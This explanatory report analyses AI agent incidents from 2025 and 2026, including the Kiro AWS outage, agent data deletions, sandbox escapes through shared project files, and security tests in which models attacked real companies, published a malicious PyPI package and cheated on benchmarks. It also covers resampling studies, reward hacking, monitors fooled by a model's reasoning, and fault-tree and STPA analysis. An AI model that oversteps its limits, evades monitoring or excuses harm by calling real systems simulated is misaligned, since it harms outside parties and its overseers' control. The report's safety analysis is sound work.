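In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). The system was down for 13 hours.

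The engineers had apparently asked the agent to fix a fault on its own, but neither Amazon nor its employees have said what the fault was. The employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which is normally necessary. Neither side reported any lost data, so the harm was the interruption.

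The outage was minor by the standards of cloud outages. Amazon says it affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that it was in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected. It also said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual command, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI work without intervention.

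Amazon is right that the outage depended on the permissions. With a narrower role, the agent's plan would probably have failed with an error message. But the permissions do not explain why the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment. That can be a sensible repair on a practice system, where nobody notices the interruption. An engineer could have done the same to the live system, but would probably have thought of the customers first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let outsiders check.

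The word "coincidence" is therefore hard to defend. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them, but lacks the employee's knowledge of which actions would be reckless. Amazon has partly recognised this in its remedy, which requires peer review for access to production so that a second person can question the plan as well as the permissions.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the earlier outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The next day, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The statements are compatible if the earlier incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company has not explained this, and there is too little detail to count the incident as a confirmed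 case.

A series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 differs from cases in which an agent crossed a boundary. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* cites internal documents that mentioned a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. In the AI-related incident, an engineer made the change, acting on inaccurate advice. Fortune also reported that an Amazon executive acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site.

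Requiring approval need not slow an agent much. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by one of the Kiro team's own agents only read information. A company could require approval for the rest without sending its staff too many requests, which led Claude Code's users to approve almost everything. But reading is not always harmless, as when the PocketOS agent found its token by reading a file.

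### How common such losses are

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The Russian news site RIAMO gives more detail in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded actual harm in 137 cases, 65 of them through deleted data, so the total of 188 must include cases without actual harm. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

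Cyera estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The company sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and dramatic failures are more likely to be reported publicly. The figures can't show how often agents delete things by mistake, but they suggest that the missing confirmation step at Replit and Railway was typical of the failures that become public.

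A tool's design can lead an agent to a destructive command. Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, says its older versions suggested a complete reset whenever a database got into a state they could not handle. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. An agent that follows a trusted tool's suggestion is not obviously misbehaving. Prisma removed the reset command in version 8.

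In October 2026, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* adds that TV4's programme director did not completely rule out AI. Only the failed backup is established so far, because neither TV4 nor the production company has explained what happened.

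In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, several banks and American air traffic authorities. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that faulty upgrades caused most of the failures and that the affected organisations ruled out hacking. Many people suspected rogue AI, but the outages were not confinement failures. Forlini (2026) explains in *'A failure of implementation'* that AI contributed indirectly. It had found so many security flaws that technical staff were rushing out repairs, and some of the repairs broke things.

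In a smaller case that month, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. As in the larger cases, the data could be recovered because the agent's deletion did not reach every copy.

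### Copies and files that connect back to the live system

In September 2026, a developer told a coding agent to test repairs on copies and leave the working files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The old test copy contained 614 folders that looked ordinary but were pointers to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is much less well supported than the Replit or PocketOS cases. The fault is plausible, however, and an agent could cause this damage while trying to obey the instruction if the copy is not fully separate from the original.

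Changes an agent makes to shared files can also take effect outside the sandbox much later. Coding agents work in a project folder that programs outside the sandbox, such as the programmer's editor, also use. Some files in the folder contain settings or commands that these programs act on automatically, and the agent's permissions allow it to write such files. When an outside program reads one, it acts with the user's full rights, and the sandbox cannot control the result.

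In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found variations of this weakness in several widely used coding agents. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox directly, because a trusted component outside it completed the escape. They looked for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and their demonstrations used hostile instructions. But the programs outside the sandbox respond to a file's contents regardless of why it was written.

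An invented example shows how an agent could damage a live system by accident. An agent repairing a stock-control program adds a start-up step that empties the database, so that each test starts with no old data. Inside the sandbox, the step empties a practice database, and all the tests pass. The next morning, a programmer opens the project on a computer connected to the live database. The editor runs the start-up step, which deletes the company's stock records. The agent finished its work hours earlier, and its transcript records only a successful repair.

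The makers of these tools disagree about how much of this is their responsibility. Cursor fixed the faults reported in its product. Google downgraded two reports about its Antigravity tool because it considered the faults difficult to exploit (Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*). Difficulty is a reasonable measure of the danger from attackers, who have to find a way in. It is a poorer measure of the risk of accidents, because an agent may edit thousands of project files during ordinary work, and changing the wrong one once is enough to cause an accident.

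Users could inspect every file before opening a project, but they would have to know which files other programs take instructions from. Miner notes that coding tools increasingly accept one another's settings files, so the list of such files keeps growing and nobody is responsible for all of it. A programmer who has carefully checked the sandbox's settings may still not know that the next program to open the folder will carry out the agent's instructions.

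## Was it the infrastructure or the model?

Amazon blamed its December outage on a misconfigured role and called the AI's involvement a coincidence. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, because nobody can repeat the outage with a different agent. The security tests of 2026 left better evidence because Anthropic had full transcripts. It could rerun a model from the point where it made its decision, change one detail and see whether the model acted differently. The results led Anthropic to revise its account of what had gone wrong.

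### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that real systems were simulated. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own once it recognised a real company.

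By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. In its full assessment in September, it called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied only on what Claude said it believed.

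The company still thinks the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's environments had been offline as intended, but it adds that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. AISI came to a similar view of its own case. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute admitting that its design choices and settings enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In October, AISI (2026) added that alignment failures had contributed, but that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the models behave.

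Some critics see talk of a model's motives as a distraction. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to reports that models have "gone rogue". In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national access to advanced AI, they argue that such language shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment.

Their objection to the word "rogue" is fair, but a fault in the model would not excuse its developer. Anthropic trained Claude and wrote the prompts, so it is responsible for both. An incident can also have more than one cause. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that stopped at the first sign that a company was real. Experiments can show how much depended on the model once the network was open.

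### The Hugging Face incident

Woodward and Rogoyski were writing mainly about OpenAI's incident, in which the models got past an existing barrier. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skills, with reduced safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The models could install software packages through an internal service but had no direct internet access. They broke out through a previously unknown flaw in that service, then entered Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

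Woodward and Rogoyski think the models did what OpenAI had told them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits. An investigation inside OpenAI makes the models look less innocent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

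Broken infrastructure contributed here too. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The tasks were to exploit particular software flaws, and the benchmark's developers could not always tell whether a flaw was exploitable.

The state of the barrier is therefore a poor guide to how much the model was to blame. In July, Anthropic cited the contrast between its open connection and OpenAI's defeated barrier as one reason to see its own incidents as operational. An open connection means the model didn't need to attack anything to get out, but it doesn't affect how the model will treat the third parties it reaches.

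Two of the three investigators at OpenAI came from METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents was initially planned for eight weeks, but no findings had been published by early December 2026. Most of the evidence about those incidents therefore comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, although many of its published results count against its own models.

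### Replaying a decision with one detail changed

Anthropic's most informative method is resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, edit something the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If a continuation lasts several turns, a Claude model simulates the replies that websites and computers would have sent. Another model grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action. The researchers then compare the results with unedited reruns to see whether the edit changed how often the harmful action occurs.

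Anthropic used this method on parts of the run in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A domain record showing a years-old business | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
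| A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version, which would make the difference between 69% and 67% a single run. Giving the model more proof that the company was real changed almost nothing, which makes sense because the model had already written that it was real. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a large effect.

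This result supports both sides of the dispute. A sentence from the operator might have prevented the attack, and leaving it out was Anthropic's mistake. But the model treated the lack of a prohibition as permission. Few companies post notices forbidding break-ins, and a human tester would not need one. When asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Only 1.5% of reruns contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack.

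### What stopped Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. If a false belief explained its behavior, as Anthropic first thought, evidence against that belief should have changed that behavior.

Anthropic tested this at two points in the run that ended with a malicious package on PyPI. At action 58 the model was still exploring, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the plan. The researchers added signs, such as certificate details, that the systems were real or fake, and let the model continue for five turns.

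At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, whatever the evidence.

When a line of output stated unambiguously that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The operator's prompt had said there was no internet access, which arguably gave the model a reason to doubt a certificate that suggested otherwise. But the model had also written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, so once it accepted that the registry might be real, the obvious step was to stop and check. Anthropic found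 that it never systematically tested whether the registry was real.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. In reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder saying that only the systems named in the model's task were in scope. Without it, the model never stopped. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

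This complicates Anthropic's July view that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A rule in the opening prompt could be hundreds of turns old by the time it applied. But the model would have read the rule before settling on a plan, and replays of AISI's case suggest that early warnings work much better than late ones.

In those replays, Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), when the warning came before the attack on the software project, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Its own progress notes seem to have led it to treat the plan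 as sound.

In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that three other models, replayed from the same kind of starting point, launched the attack in 0% to 13% of runs. This is the most direct evidence of how much the model mattered, because the model changed while the circumstances stayed much the same. The comparison may still make the other models look safer than they are, since they were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written and may have been less inclined to continue its plan. Kumari adds that AISI saw other models carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulated tests, so the tendency is not unique to Mythos 5.

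### The model that stopped

Anthropic's other reason for optimism in July was that its research model had stopped after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The model might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of it stopping within 200 actions would have been about two in three. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

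What the model took to be real did affect its behaviour. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, but always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. In another replay, they showed the model only clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It attacked nothing, but always began searching for another target that might be simulated. A model that cannot quit and keeps searching in this way may eventually mistake a real system for a practice one.

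### What questions and internal signals could show

Resampling can show what changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the model knew it was doing harm. Anthropic tried to find out by pausing the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said so, although it had seen far more of the real internet.

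The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Some of its answers contradicted one another, so they cannot all have been honest reports of one belief. Rewording a question also changed the answers, so these percentages don't measure the model's beliefs precisely.

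Anthropic also showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias that built up over the run. Some of the gap may instead come from the prompt's false statement about the internet, which the fresh copies had not read. The research model had a smaller gap of the same kind, and it admitted bias much more readily when questioned.

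The researchers looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not put into words, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translations included a signal that the environment was real. A second tool found slightly more activity linked to words such as "perhaps" than in comparable text. Both results suggest hidden doubt, but the translation tool can invent things.

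The same tool sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this could just be an accurate description of what the model wrote, which was an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's conclusion that the reasoning was biased doesn't depend on such awareness, since people also reason in biased ways without noticing.

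### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, far too few to compare models fairly. The company therefore built simulations of the incidents in which an automated auditor plays the people, websites and computers that the model under test interacts with.

In one scenario, the model has to capture a flag that it can reach only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In another scenario, the model gets a software or data engineering task, unrelated to hacking, that it cannot finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

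| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is an extreme case in the harm figures, which come from 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, as Anthropic emphasises, but they still caused severe harm somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Newer models improved more consistently in the sandbox test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to cross the boundary, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

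Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with several models. In one replay, each model took a single turn from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, the lowest rate of any model, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But in the replay of the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where that model had begun on its target's neighbours.

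The simulated incidents are hard to interpret, mainly because the models were right to call them simulations. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors.

A model that recognizes a simulation and attacks an invented company anyway may be behaving acceptably, because the attack hurts nobody. But a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation can do serious damage, as Mythos 5 did when it published its package. Researchers cannot distinguish these two dispositions using the simulated test.

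A model's suspicions can also distort the results in either direction. It may attack more freely if it thinks the victims are fake, or behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. In September, Anthropic warned that this problem may grow as models become more capable.

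These rates also don't predict how often such behaviour will occur in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tried to provoke it and the tasks were impossible by design. Anthropic doesn't know how often models meet similar conditions in real work.

### Learning from broken training tasks

Anthropic suspects its models learned some of this behaviour from faulty tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Suppose a task is impossible because a file is missing, but its automatic checker accepts a forged result. Only forgeries succeed, so training strengthens forging. Researchers call this reward hacking. After enough of these tasks, a model may learn to get around obstacles in general.

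Such faults were common. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks with their tools and scoring) for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

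To test the hypothesis, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments. Models had already cheated in some of them during training, and reviewers had found that the rest would allow cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the variant broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same simulations.

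In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, the specially trained variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Eight of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did. But Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations in other circumstances, so its clean record in this scenario should be interpreted with caution.

The experiment shows that faulty tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they produced it in Mythos 5. Normal training mixes faulty environments with many sound ones, whereas all 80 of the variant's training environments allowed cheating. Anthropic says cheating in training is unlikely to be the only cause.

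Its search of the training records was also inconclusive. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. The rate did not increase during training, though it probably would have if the tasks had steadily rewarded such reasoning.

A smaller finding closely resembles what happened on PyPI. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that a website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which could not be solved in the intended way. The model was right that it was in a simulation, as it usually is in training, so it may have learned to assume this whenever it is unsure.

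If the hypothesis is right, the model's fault originated in faulty infrastructure. Irregular left its exercises open without noticing, and Anthropic built training environments faster than it could check them. Woodward and Rogoyski's concern about human responsibility applies to both.

The evidence that better training tasks help is firmer. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it on a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst). The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training partly because its employees found the model trained without them much more usable.

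## Modelling a chain of faults

In the January 2026 run, a lost target, a broken stop command and an open network caused harm only because they occurred together. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have studied such combinations for decades. Their methods can identify which faults in a chain mattered most and estimate how often the whole chain will occur, though that estimate requires data that AI companies rarely have.

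### A fault tree for the January run

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as an engine failure, and works back to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explained the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated that manual for spacecraft.

Gates connect each event to the events below it. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, and with an OR gate, it happens if any one of them does.

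At the top of the January tree, the agent breaks into a stranger's machine. Below that is an AND gate with three branches:

- The agent searches outside its exercise (AND):
  - The target becomes unreachable (OR): two machines share an address, the target fails to start, or a timer shuts it down.
  - The run continues (AND): the stop command fails, and nobody steps in.
  - The prompt sets no limit on the search.
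- The exercise has a route to the internet.
- The agent finds an outside machine that it can enter.

In January, a shared address caused the loss of the target. Either of the other two causes, which come from OpenAI's 2024 exercise and the research model's run, could have started the same chain of faults.

Engineers look for the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has three such sets, each made up of one way of losing the target and the same five other events. Preventing address conflicts, which started the chain, would therefore have removed only one route to the break-in, while a working stop command or a closed network would have removed all three.

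NASA's handbook warns that a tree includes only the faults its author considers realistic. An analyst who drew this tree before the test and believed the exercise was offline might have left out the internet and concluded that no break-in was possible.

The gates also represent every event as either happening or not. This suits a network connection better than a rule in a prompt, whose effect can vary. For instance, how well a reminder of the task's scope restrained Mythos 5 depended on how recently the model had read it.

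### Multiplying along the chain

To estimate how often a chain occurs, engineers multiply the probabilities of its steps. Each probability has to take account of the steps before it:

P(break-in) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) × P(E | A, B, C, D) × P(F | A, B, C, D, E)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the probability of B in runs where A has happened. The numbers below are illustrative and apply to a prompt that doesn't limit the search.

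| Step, given the steps above it | Faults that come and go | Faults already in place |
|---|---|---|
| A. The target becomes unreachable | 2% | 2% |
| B. The stop command fails | 5% | 100% |
| C. Nobody steps in | 90% | 90% |
| D. The network is open | 1% | 100% |
| E. The agent searches outside the exercise | 50% | 50% |
| F. It gets into an outsider's machine | 20% | 20% |
| All six steps | About 1 in 1.1 million | About 1 in 560 |

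In the middle column, the stop command and the network each fail occasionally. In the last column, both faults are present from the start, as they were in January, and a break-in becomes 2,000 times as likely with the same agent and task.

Leaving out the conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose agents search outside the exercise in 1% of all runs, because most tasks work and give them no reason to. An analyst who used that figure for step E would underestimate the risk fifty-fold, since the chain reaches step E only after the task has broken.

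### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often defend a system with several safeguards, hoping that at least one will work. Suppose there are three, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The remaining failures are independent and add 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than one in a million. The total is still about one in a thousand, a thousand times the first estimate.

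A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that figure, although assuming independence would make the risk appear to fall to one in 100 million. Halving the shared fraction, which engineers call the beta factor, would halve the risk. The simple version of the calculation assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, while more detailed versions allow it to disable only some.

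Safeguards in a nuclear plant can fail together if they share a design, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. In Irregular's exercises, one mistaken belief could have weakened several apparently separate safeguards. Both companies thought the exercises were offline, which may explain why nobody tested the connection, why the prompt set no limits and why Anthropic was comfortable running without its release safeguards.

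A model's reasoning can also be a shared cause of failure. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that the environment was simulated. Those false claims had also overridden the model's own caution. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

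Sharing a supplier has a similar effect on whole companies, as it did for the four that relied on Irregular. If four developers each had a separate test environment with an independent 0.1% chance of an opening, the chance that all four had one would be one in a trillion. If they shared a single environment, it would be 0.1%. Sharing does make it less likely that at least one developer has an opening, since separate environments would give a fault four chances to occur, but an opening in the shared environment affects all four developers.

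### A fault in one run or in all of them

A probability of one in a thousand can describe two very different situations. Suppose a developer plans 10,000 runs.

If the fault can occur independently in each run, about ten runs will have it. The chance that none will is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%.

If the fault is in the template that the platform copies to make every sandbox, there is a 99.9% chance that no run has it and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is ten faulty runs in both situations, but a fault in the shared template can't produce exactly ten.

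A fixed fault is easier to find, because anyone who inspects a single sandbox will see it. Until someone looks, a record without break-ins is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If an open network led to a break-in once in every 23,500 runs, a developer who completed 10,000 runs on it would have about a 65% chance of seeing none.

At least part of Irregular's problem was a persistent fault, since the January model and Anthropic's research model found the same route to the internet in different exercises months apart.

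### What six runs in 141,006 can predict

The rate of one in 23,500 comes from Anthropic's first search, which found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If every run had been independent, the usual 95% margin of error would put the underlying rate between about one in 11,000 and one in 64,000.

The six runs were not independent. Four used the same exercise and attacked the same company, so counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000. All six took place in environments from one supplier, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs used that supplier. It also does not say how many runs had a confirmed internet connection, only that Claude "could have" obtained access in them. The rate among runs that were connected may have been much higher.

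The search also missed transcripts, including the January run. After Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts, it had found seven runs with break-ins in total, or one in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, but Claude had not become any safer. The wider search included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was presumably much less likely.

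Irregular uses another denominator, its advanced simulations, and says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. It has not published the number of incidents or simulations, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

Even an accurate rate for the past would be little help in predicting the next test. The faults tended to matter late in long runs, so longer tests would probably raise the rate per run, and a different model might be more or less likely to use an opening. Irregular says it has fixed the faults behind these incidents. Future risk therefore depends mainly on whether another environment has an unknown opening, and we can't learn that from a count of past break-ins.

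### Unsafe instructions and false beliefs

A fault tree is less helpful when every part does what its designer intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative in the early 2000s called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a picture of the process's current state, and if that picture is wrong, a sensible instruction can be dangerous.

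STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this idea before an accident happens. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and identify which states of the system could lead to them. They then map who controls what, look for instructions that could be unsafe, and ask why a controller might give them. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and Anthropic's security tests provide an example of each.

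| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The prompts did not limit where the agent could look for the flag |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The prompt set a hacking task and denied internet access while the network was open |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests months after the first break-in |
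| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The January run continued until it had used up its token budget |

The loss to prevent here is harm to an outsider. The system is in a dangerous state when an agent with a hacking task can reach outsiders. Irregular controlled the network, Anthropic controlled the prompt, and the agent controlled the attack.

The statement that there was no internet access did harm only because it was false. The harness delivered it correctly and the model read it, so an engineer looking for a broken part could have missed the problem. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if the statement is false and how anyone would find out.

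In this case, Anthropic's staff misunderstood how the network was set up and passed their mistake on to the model through the prompt. Feedback during the runs could have corrected them, but they mostly reviewed transcripts afterwards. In January, the model tried to give up eight times, which clearly showed that something was wrong, but nobody was watching. The model had better feedback than the staff because it was getting responses from real websites, but the prompt gave it a reason to misinterpret those responses.

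The practical rule from this analysis is that a prompt should not describe the network unless the description has just been tested. But a true description may not be enough, since Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. An analyst therefore also has to consider cases where the controller has an accurate picture of the situation and still makes a bad choice.

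STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is. That is a drawback for anyone choosing between two expensive safeguards, but it also means the method can be useful when nobody has reliable probabilities.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for the accidents he thought inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. He also warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact and may hide faults from the operators.

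In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied why some organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems had few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers. The organisations they called highly reliable investigated small errors, practised constantly, kept backups and let junior staff stop an operation. Even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck, for example, can halt a landing.

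Irregular's exercises were complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody foresaw that an invented company name, an open network and a false prompt would combine to produce an attack on a real business. But the exercises were not tightly coupled. Unlike the operators of an overheating reactor, the people running the test could have paused it without hurting anybody during the roughly 1,300 actions Mythos 5 took trying to publish its package.

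The PocketOS deletion fits Perrow's theory better. It took nine seconds, so nobody had time to intervene, and it made the backups unavailable along with the database. Even there, a delay on deletions would have loosened the coupling, and Railway has since added one.

On the whole, these cases support the Berkeley researchers' view that good habits can prevent accidents. If a request to stop had halted the January run until someone looked at it, as a sailor's signal halts a landing, the agent would not have reached a stranger's machine. Checking the network would have been an equally ordinary precaution.

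However, AI testers have less chance to build such habits. A carrier's crew works with much the same aircraft for years, while new AI models arrive every few months. AISI's decision to allow open internet access became unsafe as models improved, although nobody had changed the network. Irregular's usual deadline of two or three days also leaves little time to investigate small anomalies.

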